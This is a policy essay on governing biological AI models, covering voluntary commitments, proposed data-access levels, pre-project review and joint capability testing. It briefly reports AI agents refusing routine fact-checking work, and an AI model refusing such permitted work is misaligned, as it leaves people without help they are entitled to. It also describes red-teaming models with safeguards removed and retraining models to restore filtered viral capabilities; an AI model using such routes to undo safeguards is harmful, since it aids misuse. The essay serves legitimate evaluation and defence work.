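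The commitments give each side something to hold the other to. People who favour caution can cite the duty to assess a model before release, while those who favour openness can cite the statement that nobody should overstate risks or use them as "an unjustified excuse to limit open science". A company that cites safety as its reason for keeping a model closed therefore owes other researchers an explanation, at least if its staff have signed.

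The word "identified" weakens the exception. A laboratory that never looks for risks will not identify any, so the exception never applies and the laboratory releases the model. The separate promise to evaluate software is meant to prevent this, but outsiders can rarely check whether a signatory has kept it.

People who have not signed can also undo a signatory's precautions, such as filtering the training data. Bloomfield and colleagues report that within weeks of the original Evo's release, other scientists had retrained it on data from a harmless family of viruses that infect humans. Something similar happened to Evo 2 within a month of publication, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* (2025). An assessment before release therefore needs to cover what the model could do after others modify it, as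 well as what it can do when released.

### What came next

Rosetta Commons and its partners held a Responsible Biodesign Workshop in Washington, DC, on 10 January 2025 to help put the commitments into practice. About 40 people attended in person. The evening before, protein designers gave introductory talks for policy specialists. Rosetta Commons' *Biodesign in Focus* (2025) lists four workshop sessions, on the biosecurity landscape, pandemic preparedness, the step from digital design to physical molecule, and ways to carry out the commitments.

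The recommended actions, published that June in *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* (Rivera, Hanke and colleagues, 2025), concentrate on three priorities: DNA synthesis screening that still works on AI-designed sequences, assessment of the risks and benefits of design tools, and regular forums where scientists and policy specialists can meet. No laboratory could create these shared resources alone, and several of the 2024 promises are hard to keep without them. For example, a laboratory cannot apply a standard evaluation until one exists. The three priorities do not include checking whether individual signatories keep their promises.

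After the Spirit of Asilomar summit in California in February 2025, three months of drafting produced 27 short texts, which the organisers called entreaties, instead of a single statement like the one from the 1975 Asilomar meeting. An entreaty needed endorsements from at least 10% of attendees to be published, according to Rice University. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (2025) gives the minimum as 30 people.

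A low threshold for endorsement lets a text be more specific, since it does not need to satisfy everyone. The proposals in the entreaty on AI, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biotechnology*, include a confidential log of orders for synthetic molecules, an idea from Seattle that the 2024 statement left out. The entreaty also suggests tiers of access for AI models, loosely based on laboratory safety levels and related to the proposed Biosecurity Data Levels, which sort training data by risk. It acknowledges that many of the possible safeguards do not exist yet or lack adequate testing, and it calls for regulations and incentives as well as technical fixes. But a text endorsed by a tenth of a meeting carries less authority. A funder could cite it as a source of ideas but not as the settled view of the field.

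GMWatch, which campaigns against genetic engineering, reports in *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) on an open statement by civil society groups, scientists and academics. They challenged the democratic legitimacy of any proposals from the summit and argued that scientists should not regulate themselves. The objection applies at least as strongly to the 2024 statement, which only developers could sign. Its signatories promise to seek diverse views and inform the public, but they give the public no part in deciding whether they have done enough.

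Other codes differ mainly in whom they address. The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines of 2021, which Chinese and American specialists developed with an international network of science academies, contain ten principles for all the life sciences. They are even more general than the protein designers' 2024 statement, because governments and institutions are meant to adapt them into their own codes. The World Health Organization's 2022 framework for responsible use of the life sciences divides responsibilities among governments, institutions, funders, publishers and scientists. Neither was written mainly for people who train AI models. NTI's *Bio Funders Compact* (2024) is for organisations that fund research. Its members share good practice, which can include records of projects they declined to fund, and it has a section on ensuring compliance. Funders can attach conditions to their money, whereas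 the organisers of the protein designers' statement said they did not intend to enforce it.

### Long on principle, short on action

Soon after the launch of the 2024 statement, *Toward Managing AI Bio Risk*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, made a common criticism by calling the statement's commitments "long on general principles and relatively short on concrete actions". The commentary still welcomed the promise of further revision.

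Bloomfield and colleagues, two of whom had signed the statement as supporters, called it a crucial first step but argued that voluntary assessment would not be enough. Society does not rely on scientists' voluntary promises to protect human research subjects or to keep live Ebola virus contained. They gave three reasons for treating biological models the same way: academics are under pressure to publish quickly, model developers lack expertise in biosecurity, and there is no standard way to assess the risk. They wanted governments to require evaluations for a narrow class of advanced models.

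Better drafting would solve only some of these problems. A promise to involve an outside biosecurity specialist would address the lack of expertise, but no wording can produce a standard test that nobody has developed. Wording alone will not remove the pressure to publish either, although if a journal required an assessment with each paper, competing laboratories would at least face the same delay.

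When GeekWire asked whether the statement would have any effect, Haydon said implementation was "the next and most important step". He expected researchers to work it out with funders, publishers and policymakers, because each area of AI has its own risks and a rule for chatbots may not suit molecular biology. The signatories also promised to help develop the detailed processes later, and the statement lets each of them carry out the commitments in whatever way is appropriate.

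This reply has real support, since detailed technical rules written in March 2024 might well have been wrong. Curtis and colleagues show how much the tools differ. One generates the backbone of a new protein, another proposes amino acids to fit a backbone, and a third predicts the shape of an existing sequence, so no single test would suit all of them. Simple cut-offs can also mislead. Some policies target models trained with a lot of computing power, but one of the most effective predictors of how mutations affect viral proteins can be trained on an ordinary laptop in minutes.

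But this argument applies only to the content of the tests. Drafters can say who will carry out an evaluation, when, and where the result will appear without knowing which test is best. The argument has also become less persuasive because, more than two years after the launch, signatories can no longer explain the lack of detail by saying the text is new.

Drafters can also settle a commitment's scope early, but it is easy to get wrong. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) describes the promises that seven companies made in July 2023 about their most powerful AI models. These promises applied to models more powerful overall than the industry's current frontier, so a company behind its rivals could release a new model that they didn't cover. The White House changed the wording when eight more companies signed in September. The protein designers' promise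 covers "our protein design software", which leaves it unclear whether the promise includes a general-purpose model that designs proteins or an altered version of somebody else's model.

### Making one commitment checkable

The promise to evaluate software is a good candidate for rewriting, because the default of openness depends on it. Signatories currently promise to evaluate their software "continuously" and to seek to reduce "all meaningful" risks. Nobody can name a date on which a signatory has failed to do something continuously, and a developer can decide after seeing a result that the risk was not meaningful. A stricter version could use the term "capability of concern", which means something a model can do that could make a large biological harm easier:

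> Before we release a new or substantially retrained model that can predict or design proteins, we will write a dated plan. It will list the capabilities of concern we will test for and the results that would lead us to restrict access. A named biosecurity specialist from outside our team will review the plan before testing starts and the results afterwards. We will publish a summary on the model's download page on the day of release, and update it every 12 months for as long as we distribute the model. If we skip a step or withhold a detail for security reasons, we will say so in the summary.

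Suppose a laboratory releases a model for designing enzymes. Anyone can open the download page that day and see whether there is a summary, who reviewed the work and whether the plan came before the tests. A year later, they can check for the update. Neither check requires access to the laboratory or an opinion on how dangerous the model is.

Curtis and colleagues recommend preregistration, which means committing to a method before seeing the results. Writing the plan first stops a team from raising the threshold once a model has crossed it. To prevent backdating, the team could leave a copy with the university's biosafety office before testing begins.

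A careless team could still choose tests that its model was sure to pass, but other specialists could see that choice and criticise both the team and the reviewer who approved it. The larger problem is the work that assessment requires. Small academic groups may not know a biosecurity specialist, and Curtis and colleagues consider it impractical and unnecessary to evaluate every model. Drafters could let developers publish a short explanation instead of the full assessment if their model has no plausible route to a capability of concern and the outside reviewer agrees.

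Fewer than 186 people would probably sign this version. But a field can keep the broad statement for everyone and invite willing laboratories to adopt the stricter promise first. If those laboratories find it workable, funders and journals could copy the tested wording into their own conditions.

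## Reviewing a project before the model is built

*Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a risk-benefit review, a structured weighing of a project's possible harms and gains, while a research group is still planning a model or applying for a grant. By the time a model is finished, the developer has spent the training money and a paper is often half written. Biologists who work with dangerous pathogens already go through something similar before they start an experiment, but model developers rarely do. Hanke and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 1,100 biological AI models in which fewer than 1.5% had any safeguards against misuse.

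### Why so early

Many biological AI models have a known purpose from the start. The developers of EVEScape, for example, set out to predict which mutations let a virus evade immunity, so anyone who read the plan could have seen that the model would be dual-use. General-purpose models, by contrast, pick up biology largely as a by-product of training on enormous amounts of text, and companies often learn what a model can do only by testing it. Hanke and colleagues suspect that people have also come to rely on testing biological models after they are built, even though there is less need to wait.

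Starting early also makes some precautions easier. Leaving hazardous data out of a training set takes little work while the team is still choosing the data. Removing knowledge from a trained model is less tested and probably easier to reverse. A team that knows it will need an outside evaluation can include the cost in its grant application. Releasing open weights is irreversible, so a team that plans to release them has to settle any doubts beforehand.

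The argument for early review is weaker for broad models such as Evo 2, which are not proposed for a single purpose. Reviewers can look at the data and the planned release, but they have to guess at abilities that may not appear until after training. They can use an early review to decide how the model should be tested later, but it cannot replace those tests.

### What triggers a review

Most biological AI models pose no substantial risk, so reviewing every one would waste a lot of time. Under the framework, a project needs review if its developers can reasonably expect the model to have a capability of concern, or if they plan to train it on sensitive data about pathogens.

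One source for the capabilities is *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025), which identifies AI equivalents of the kinds of laboratory experiment that US policy already treated as dual-use. One example is the ability to design changes that help a pathogen spread. Pannu and colleagues chose capabilities over a list of named pathogens because biologists can now move traits between organisms, so a list goes out of date and gives false reassurance about whatever is missing from it. They also gave priority to pandemic-scale harms, since a toxin can kill many people but does not spread from person to person. They acknowledge that traditional biosafety gives more attention to smaller, more common accidents. By their account, scientists had fully demonstrated only one of their example capabilities as of May 2025. Hanke and colleagues add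 the ability to help someone get around safeguards such as DNA synthesis screening.

Nobody can be sure what a model will do before it is built, so Hanke and colleagues tell developers to assume that their project will succeed. A group that promises a funder its model will predict how viruses change cannot then call that outcome unlikely on the risk form.

The data trigger requires less guesswork because a team knows what it plans to train on. It uses the Biosecurity Data Levels, a proposed scale from 0 to 4 that sorts biological data by the risk of training AI on it.

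### The Biosecurity Data Levels

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes the levels most fully. Several of the same people made the case to a wider scientific audience in *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*. The 100 or more researchers who endorsed the 2025 Asilomar entreaty on AI backed controls on data in general, not these five levels, which came later. The levels have a similar name to laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales are unrelated, so level 3 data need not come from a level 3 laboratory.

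| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Open, with optional monitoring |
| 1 | The general make-up of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) | Managed access, with activity logs and download limits |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals cross between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Accredited users, with hardware keys and hidden marks that help to trace leaks |
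| 3 | How viruses likely to infect people spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of each use, within a secure computing environment |
| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than the known natural forms | Screening in advance, within a secure environment with further monitoring |

The secure environments for levels 3 and 4 would be trusted research environments, in which researchers send their code to the data and staff check the results before they are released. Health researchers in England already analyse patient records this way through a system called OpenSAFELY. Training a large AI model would need far more computing power than these environments usually provide.

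Some evidence supports treating viral data as special. Removing viruses from the training data of Evo 2 and EvolutionaryScale's protein model, ESM3, made both worse at tasks involving viruses. When some of the people who proposed the levels then retrained Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans, it became better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. But this second result raises doubts about the order of the levels, which are best treated as hypotheses for now. The scale ranks laboratory measurements of what a virus does as more dangerous than its sequence alone, yet training on sequences, which by themselves belong in level 1, improved an ability that the scale associates with level 3. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that they would have to revise the scale if this worked well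 in general.

The wording of levels 1 to 4 is also a problem, because every definition uses the phrase "reasonably anticipated". Bloomfield and colleagues criticise earlier US policies for asking scientists to make this judgement, because people apply the phrase inconsistently. They want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, which would replace the general definitions with specific virus families, data types and quantities.

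A commentator at the University of Virginia, who admires the proposal, raises a harder objection in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026). Scientists shared the new coronavirus's genome openly on 10 January 2020. Within weeks, others were studying how it entered cells, and vaccine makers were using the data to choose candidates. Much of this data might have fallen into level 3 or 4. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions during a significant outbreak, but in January 2020 an expert panel would have had to judge whether the outbreak was significant before anybody knew how far the virus would spread. Restrictions could instead lapse automatically when a health agency reports an unexplained outbreak, and the panel could decide later whether to restore them for new data. This would speed up the response but weaken security somewhat, since nobody can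 take back data that is already public.

The trigger may also cover more projects than its designers intend. Hanke and colleagues would review any project that trains on data from levels 1 to 4, apparently including data that has been public for decades, whereas Bloomfield and colleagues would restrict access only to newly created data. Public protein databases contain many viral proteins, so many ordinary protein models would probably qualify at level 1, but Hanke and colleagues expect to review only a small share of models. An institution could reconcile the broad trigger with that expectation by giving level 1 projects a short check and keeping the full review for projects that use data from levels 2 to 4 or whose models are expected to have capabilities of concern.

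### Weighing the risk and the benefit

To assess risk, reviewers ask how many capabilities of concern the model is likely to have, how severe each one is, and how many pathogens it would apply to. They also ask how easily someone could retrain the finished model to add a capability it lacks. A model that only matches what people can already download adds less risk than one that would surpass it. Open release raises the risk score, and planned safeguards lower it.

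Reviewers also consider the level, quantity and quality of the training data, and who else has it. Data that only the developers hold can increase the risk, because nobody else could easily build an equivalent model without it. Existing scoring schemes include the Global Risk Index, but the research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience designed it for finished models.

Methods for judging benefit are much less developed. Hanke and colleagues found none for biological AI models, so they borrow from a 2025 RAND tool for laboratory research. Reviewers would score what a model could contribute to treatments, vaccines, diagnosis or outbreak monitoring, how soon, and how much it would improve on existing methods. Developers would have to name a near-term public health use. That requirement seems too strict for basic research, whose best applications researchers often don't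 foresee. A more useful question is whether the project could achieve the same benefit without the dangerous capability.

The reviewers then combine the two assessments into an overall judgement. Hanke and colleagues want this to include a score as well as written reasoning, but they do not give a formula or a threshold, and say that both need more research. In the meantime, the written reasoning matters more, because a total score can hide that nearly all of a project's risk comes from one part that the team could remove.

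If substantial risk remains, the reviewers recommend precautions in proportion to it. The team can leave some data out of training or penalise the model for learning harmful sequences. It can keep the model on its own servers and screen users' requests, or use managed access, which sets each user's level of access according to need and trustworthiness. It can also withhold the weights or leave sensitive details out of the paper. In the worst cases, where the benefits are few and no precaution would be adequate, the reviewers can recommend that nobody build the model. None of the technical measures is foolproof, as retraining the Evo models showed for data filtering.

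The team can make some precautions depend on later test results through an "if-then" commitment. For example, it can promise that only approved users will get access if tests show the finished model can do a specified thing. *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Lee, 2026) applies the same approach to government policy, matching thresholds for hazardous capabilities to responses that officials can prepare in advance.

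### Who does the work

In a university, the lead researcher would report that a project meets a trigger, and a review board would help with the rest of the review. *Ten quick tips for mitigating dual-use risks* (Hattab, 2026) adapts a similar process for institutions, which identify the risk, weigh it against the benefit, and revisit the decision as the work changes.

The biosafety committee is the obvious candidate for the board, but it was created to review work with recombinant DNA. In August 2026 the US National Institutes of Health published a draft policy that would extend these committees' work to biohazards in general (NIH, 2026). The policy would still apply only to laboratory research with physical hazards such as disease-causing agents, genetically modified organisms and toxins, which do not include a model's weights. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science,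 held a workshop on the same gap in April 2025. Existing dual-use policies, which concentrate on physical laboratory work, gave reviewers little help with the risks and benefits of computational studies.

Committee members typically know about containment, protective equipment and waste. Few could tell whether a team has filtered its training data properly, or how easily retraining would restore what the filter removed. They may also never hear about the project, because a group that works only on computers has no biological material to register. Hanke and colleagues recommend training materials to help committees learn to assess computational research. Adding a machine-learning researcher and a biosecurity specialist from outside the university would also help. Few people understand AI, biosecurity and national security together, so several universities may need to share a panel.

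A company would need an ethics board to review projects and written rules about which projects require review. The board's members may be reluctant to delay a product their employer wants to sell. Appointing some outside members and having the board report to the company's directors instead of the product team would reduce that reluctance but not remove it.

Funders are in the best position to insist on a review, because they see a proposal before the work begins. Academic groups build most biological AI models, and many of these groups depend on grants. But a funder's staff may not be able to judge a model, and they never see projects that companies fund themselves.

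### What governments and funders require now

The 2024 US policy on dual-use research mainly covered laboratory work with pathogens. It also recommended that institutions voluntarily review the risks and benefits of computer models that could directly enable someone to design a dangerous agent. In May 2025, Executive Order 14292 directed officials to revise or replace the policy. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, appeared on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which means work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of several listed ways and could seriously harm society. Projects that might fit this definition need a review by their institution and then by a single national body.

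The new policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even if the research designs new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person that the US government considers a concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify a dangerous agent that resulted from the computational work. It also creates a group of officials to monitor advances in AI and biology. It drops the voluntary recommendation on models, so on this point the government now asks for less than it did in 2024. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the administration chose to monitor this use of AI rather than withhold funds from it.

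Researchers who apply for federal money must still state on a form whether each life-science proposal meets the policy's definitions. The policy counts bioinformatics as a life science, so many people who build models probably fill out the form. A university could easily add two questions to it, one about expected capabilities and one about sensitive data.

The institutional review body must have at least five members with expertise in the life sciences, but the policy does not require any of them to understand AI. The long list of specialists for the national body includes cybersecurity but not AI, though that body may add other fields. CITI Program, which provides training on research rules, points out that one passage of the policy requires a review body only at institutions whose research might be dangerous, while another requires one at every institution with federal life-science funding.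 Agencies were due to issue guidance by 17 November 2026, but none appears to have done so by early December. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their review bodies. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* states that potentially dangerous gain-of-function projects remain paused until the agency sets its own requirements.

British policy mentions AI more directly but leaves much of the decision to researchers. In 2025, UK Research and Innovation, the country's main public research funder, issued a statement that lists AI in research on pathogens or toxins as a possible source of misuse. Hanke and colleagues report that the statement encourages researchers and institutions "to seek independent expert advice and independent oversight" so that the expected benefits significantly outweigh the risks. The funder's grant terms also require attention to misuse, but Hanke and colleagues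 found no public details of how it implements this requirement.

Funders that join the Bio Funders Compact promise to review proposals for biosafety and biosecurity before funding them, check on the researchers afterwards, and put a named person or team in charge. NTI, which runs the compact, suggests that reviewers compare a project with safer ways of answering the same question and with not funding it. Grant agreements can also require researchers to report changes of plan that create new risks. Such a requirement would suit AI projects well, since a team may easily add data or change its release plans halfway through.

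However, the compact mentions computational research mainly at the point where a digital design becomes physical material. According to Hanke and colleagues, NTI's more detailed guidance on reviews before funding did not yet apply to computational work. The compact and the new US policy therefore share a weakness. A team could train a risky model and release its weights publicly without planning the physical work that would trigger either one.

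### An antibody model goes through review

Suppose a university group wants to predict how tightly antibodies bind to human proteins involved in cancer. Real projects would face most of the same decisions as this fictional one. The group has 36,000 measurements on human proteins to train on, and a collaborator has offered another 4,000 on proteins from viruses that infect people. Of those 4,000, 600 are unpublished measurements of how binding changes when the viral proteins mutate. The group plans to release the model with open weights.

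While drafting her grant application, the lead researcher fills in a one-page form. Because the project is about cancer, she does not expect a capability of concern, but she reports that the viral measurements could belong in level 3 or 4. That answer alone triggers a review. The biosafety office files the form with a list of the datasets and appoints two reviewers, a machine-learning researcher from another department and a biosecurity specialist from another university.

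The two reviewers each write an assessment before talking to each other. Both rate the risk from the human data as low. They disagree with the researcher about capabilities, because the 600 measurements might teach the model something about how viruses evade antibodies. One reviewer considers this fairly likely, while the other thinks 600 measurements are too few. Both note that nobody outside the collaboration has this data and that open weights would make whatever the model learned from it available to anyone. The office keeps both assessments on file, including the disagreement.

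For the benefit review, the group explains that the model should reduce the number of laboratory tests needed to find a promising cancer antibody. The group expects results within two years. The reviewers ask how much the viral data would contribute, and the group replies that the data might make the model slightly more accurate.

The viral data adds almost all of the project's risk and almost none of its benefit, so the chair of the review committee decides that the project can go ahead without that data. The reviewers do not need to resolve their disagreement, since the decision would be the same whichever of them was right. The chair records the reasons in a page of plain language, and the researcher can appeal to the university's head of research.

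The group removes all 4,000 viral measurements, a tenth of its data. It also agrees to test the finished model on published data. If the model predicts binding to viral proteins better than existing open models, the group will give it only to approved users. Otherwise it will release the weights as planned. The researcher adds three weeks of staff time for this test to the budget, and the funder makes the agreement a condition of the grant. If the group later wants to add viral data, it must come back to the committee first.

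Current US policy would not require any of this, because the project is purely computational. The case is also easy. If the group had wanted to design treatments for a fast-changing virus, the same 600 measurements could have been the most valuable part of the project. The reviewers could not then have simply recommended leaving them out. They would have had to consider a secure environment or restricted access, which would have made other researchers' work harder.

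### Subjective scores, delay and small laboratories

Reviewers will often disagree about what a developer should "reasonably" expect, and biosecurity experts' past predictions of AI abilities give little reason to rely on any one expert's judgment. Hanke and colleagues suggest standard criteria with worked examples, at least two independent reviewers for each case, and an anonymised registry of past decisions, which would show whether similar projects receive similar treatment. They also propose trying the process on past models before relying on it. An institution could give two panels the same ten old proposals and compare the results. Agreement on precautions would matter more than agreement on scores.

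Delay is a serious concern because most of these models are useful. Bloomfield and colleagues note that NIH committees can take months to decide who may use sensitive genetic data, and that scientists have little chance to appeal. They want guaranteed deadlines and an independent appeal for decisions about pathogen data. Hanke and colleagues warn that slow compulsory reviews could push developers towards countries or institutions with weaker oversight. As a compromise, a project could start if the reviewers miss their deadline, as long as the team leaves out the disputed data and withholds the weights until the review is finished. Most of the work could then continue without the team doing anything irreversible before the review ends.

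Triggers that are too broad can also hinder useful research. When the new US policy came out, the American Society for Microbiology objected that its broad categories would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The objection concerned laboratory research, but vague triggers for software could similarly hinder work on models that help with vaccines.

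Small laboratories would find the paperwork hardest, since they have few staff to share it. COGR, an association of research institutions, complained that even the 2024 policy placed "substantial new burdens" on researchers, review bodies and administrators. Hanke and colleagues propose a free online tool for a first check, like the one the Dutch Biosecurity Office offers for dual-use research. They also expect reviewers to reuse some findings about benefits when assessing similar models. Bloomfield and colleagues want public money for shared secure environments, and the Bio Funders Compact suggests that funders set aside part of a grant for biosafety and biosecurity. These measures would help, but reviewers' pay would still need to be funded.

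The conflict of interest at the start of the process is harder to deal with. The researcher who decides whether to report a project is also the person who loses time and perhaps funding by reporting it. For sensitive pathogen data, Bloomfield and colleagues consider complete self-regulation inappropriate and want a neutral body to enforce rules on all scientists, including those in companies. Hanke and colleagues would start with voluntary reviews and make them compulsory for the riskiest models if they prove useful. Funders could ask every applicant the two trigger questions without waiting for either proposal to be adopted. A researcher who can now keep quiet about a risky project would then have to give a false answer in writing to hide it.

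## Testing together what a model can do

Reviewers who read a project plan can only estimate what the finished model will do. Once the model exists, AI developers, biologists and biosecurity specialists need to test it together.

AI developers, biologists and biosecurity specialists could each misjudge a model's test results if they worked alone. If a general-purpose model correctly answers 90% of a set of hard questions about laboratory work, its developers can check that the questions did not appear in its training data, and can try better instructions or extra software to see whether the score rises. But they usually need an experienced biologist to tell them whether a plan based on the answers would work. The biologist may notice that the model keeps getting one small step wrong, which would ruin the experiment. A biosecurity specialist may add that a plausible attacker would have run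 out of money or equipment long before reaching that step.

### From a threat model to a report

A joint evaluation has six parts: a threat model, a question, a test, a baseline, an interpretation and a report. Each part depends on the one before it. For example, a company might be about to release an AI agent that can run protein-design software.

A threat model describes who might misuse a tool, what they want, what skills and resources they have, and what currently stops them. Biosecurity specialists are best placed to write the first draft. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) recommends considering four factors: how usable the technology is, how usable the result would be as a weapon, what an attacker would need, and how well others could prevent or limit the harm. For the protein-design agent, the evaluators might choose a biology graduate with laboratory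 access who has never used design software. Someone with no training would need a different threat model and a different test.

The question should be narrow enough for its answer to change a decision. For example, the company could ask whether a biology graduate using this agent can design a working protein in two weeks. The biologists would first need to define "working".

Biologists choose a harmless task that needs the same skills as the worrying one, such as designing a protein that sticks to a common laboratory material. A closer stand-in gives better evidence but brings the evaluators nearer to producing something hazardous. The developers should supply a version of the agent without its safeguards, because otherwise a refusal could look like a lack of ability. Refusals also hinder legitimate work. When Turner used AI agents to check the facts in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World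 Risk*, nearly every model refused at some point, and Turner finished the checking by hand.

The baseline is what the same people can do without the new agent. If 60% of the graduates succeed with it, the evaluators need to know how many would have succeeded with the design software and its manual, or with an agent that anyone can already use. Comparing the new agent with an internet search shows how much AI has helped overall, but the release decision depends more on what this agent adds to the tools already available.

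Everyone should agree on how to interpret the results before seeing them. The company could promise to release the agent as planned if it gives no advantage over existing tools, and to restrict it if graduates using it perform as well as specialists. They should also consider how a restriction would hinder legitimate research. The National Academies' committee heard that vaccine researchers waited several weeks for permission to use AlphaFold 3 because its developers had planned to block certain viral designs.

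Setting thresholds can be difficult for a new kind of test. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra planned and ran several weeks of laboratory work on three harmless organisms. OpenAI said that it did not yet have a threshold for concerning results. Without one, nobody can say that the model passed, but the simulation can still show what the model does well.

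Forecasters can help by stating in advance what a result would mean to them. Parry and colleagues asked their panel to imagine a future laboratory trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Given that result, the panel's median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. These estimates are opinions, but forecasters who have written them down will find it harder to dismiss an unwelcome result later.

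Some findings are too sensitive to publish in full. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to try to get dangerous ideas out of a version without safeguards. They worked in a secure environment and shared no details outside the testing group. OpenAI published their overall verdict that the model struggled to combine known concepts into new threats. Readers have to take this on trust, but a company could make such a verdict more credible by letting an outside specialist with no stake in the release read the full report and publicly confirm that the summary is fair.

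Companies can be much more open about how they test models. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes 28 criteria for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological capabilities, because published reports often leave out information that outsiders need to judge a test's quality. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three company reports with this standard and notes that several developers already privately give government AI institutes more detail.

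### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Written benchmark, a fixed set of questions or computer tasks | How a model compares with experts and with earlier models | Whether a person could use the answers successfully in a laboratory |
| Expert red-teaming | Abilities and weaknesses that a fixed test would miss | How often ordinary users would find them, and what other experts might have found |
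| Uplift trial | How much a model changes what a particular group of people can do | What other people, later models or more time would change |
| Laboratory validation with safe stand-ins | Whether a model's designs or instructions work physically | Whether the result would carry over to hazardous organisms |

Benchmarks are the most common kind of evidence because developers can rerun them cheaply on every new model. How useful they still are for judging risk is disputed. A METR researcher who helped lead the laboratory trial described below explains in METR (2026) that low scores used to help companies rule out danger, because a model that knew less than experts was unlikely to turn a beginner into one. Companies lost that reassurance once OpenAI's o3 matched virologists on the troubleshooting test. But a high score does not establish that a model is dangerous, because a beginner may not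 know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, examined the biological tests of eight AI companies. It found that public benchmarks had rapidly saturated, meaning that models' scores were too high to show differences between them. Even benchmarks meant to measure practical laboratory skills had saturated. Benchmarks also almost always leave out many complications of real work.

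Old benchmarks may still contain useful questions. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed which tasks still separate stronger models from weaker ones. Many no longer do, but some hard ones do, and recent models have improved most on hard tasks that may be relevant to real-world risk. Evaluators could therefore drop the easy questions and watch the hard ones for early signs of change, although the link between those hard tasks and actual harm is still theoretical.

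New questions whose answers cannot have leaked into the training data also help. In another OpenAI test that Turner describes, the model predicts the outcomes of 21 experiments that seven academics had carried out but not published. The test is small, and biologists had to contribute results they could have used in a paper.

Benchmarks can also test people who are using a model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compares novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet, on tasks done entirely at a computer. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%, and the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). But the AI group did no better on one test that asked for long written answers about virology.

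Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for a difficult virology procedure with AI as with the internet alone. The institute also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI, but measuring how much AI adds to their success requires a controlled laboratory trial.

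### The trial with 153 novices

The forecasters tried to predict the result of the largest such trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates. About half were studying a biological science, but nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had already taken a four-hour course on using AI.

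The participants worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The five tasks were harmless stand-ins for the skills needed to work with a dangerous virus. Participants received safety training, equipment and a goal for each task, but no instructions. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

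The main measure, registered before the trial, was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

That result is compatible with AI reducing success to about a quarter of the internet group's rate, and also with AI multiplying it by 2.6. The range is so wide because only nine people finished. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculated that, at the success rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial provides fairly good evidence against an enormous effect on the core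 tasks but little evidence for or against a moderate one.

The other results lean slightly in AI's favour:

- **Single tasks.** The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was significant. The clearest was in cell culture, which means keeping cells alive and growing outside the body. There, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded and 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059).
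- **Regular attenders.** Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the cell culture figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, which was a significant difference (P = 0.025). This comparison is less reliable than the full one, because leaving out people who dropped out can make the two groups less alike.
- **Speed.** The AI group succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, but was not significantly faster at the other tasks.
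- **Partial progress.** When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. A statistical model put the probability that AI helped people progress at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

Hong and colleagues also combined the evidence from all five tasks. They estimated that AI would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval (the range with 95% probability under their statistical model) of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, having seen how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Other versions of the statistical model gave similar overall estimates. Together, the findings suggest that the AI models of mid-2025 helped novices a little.

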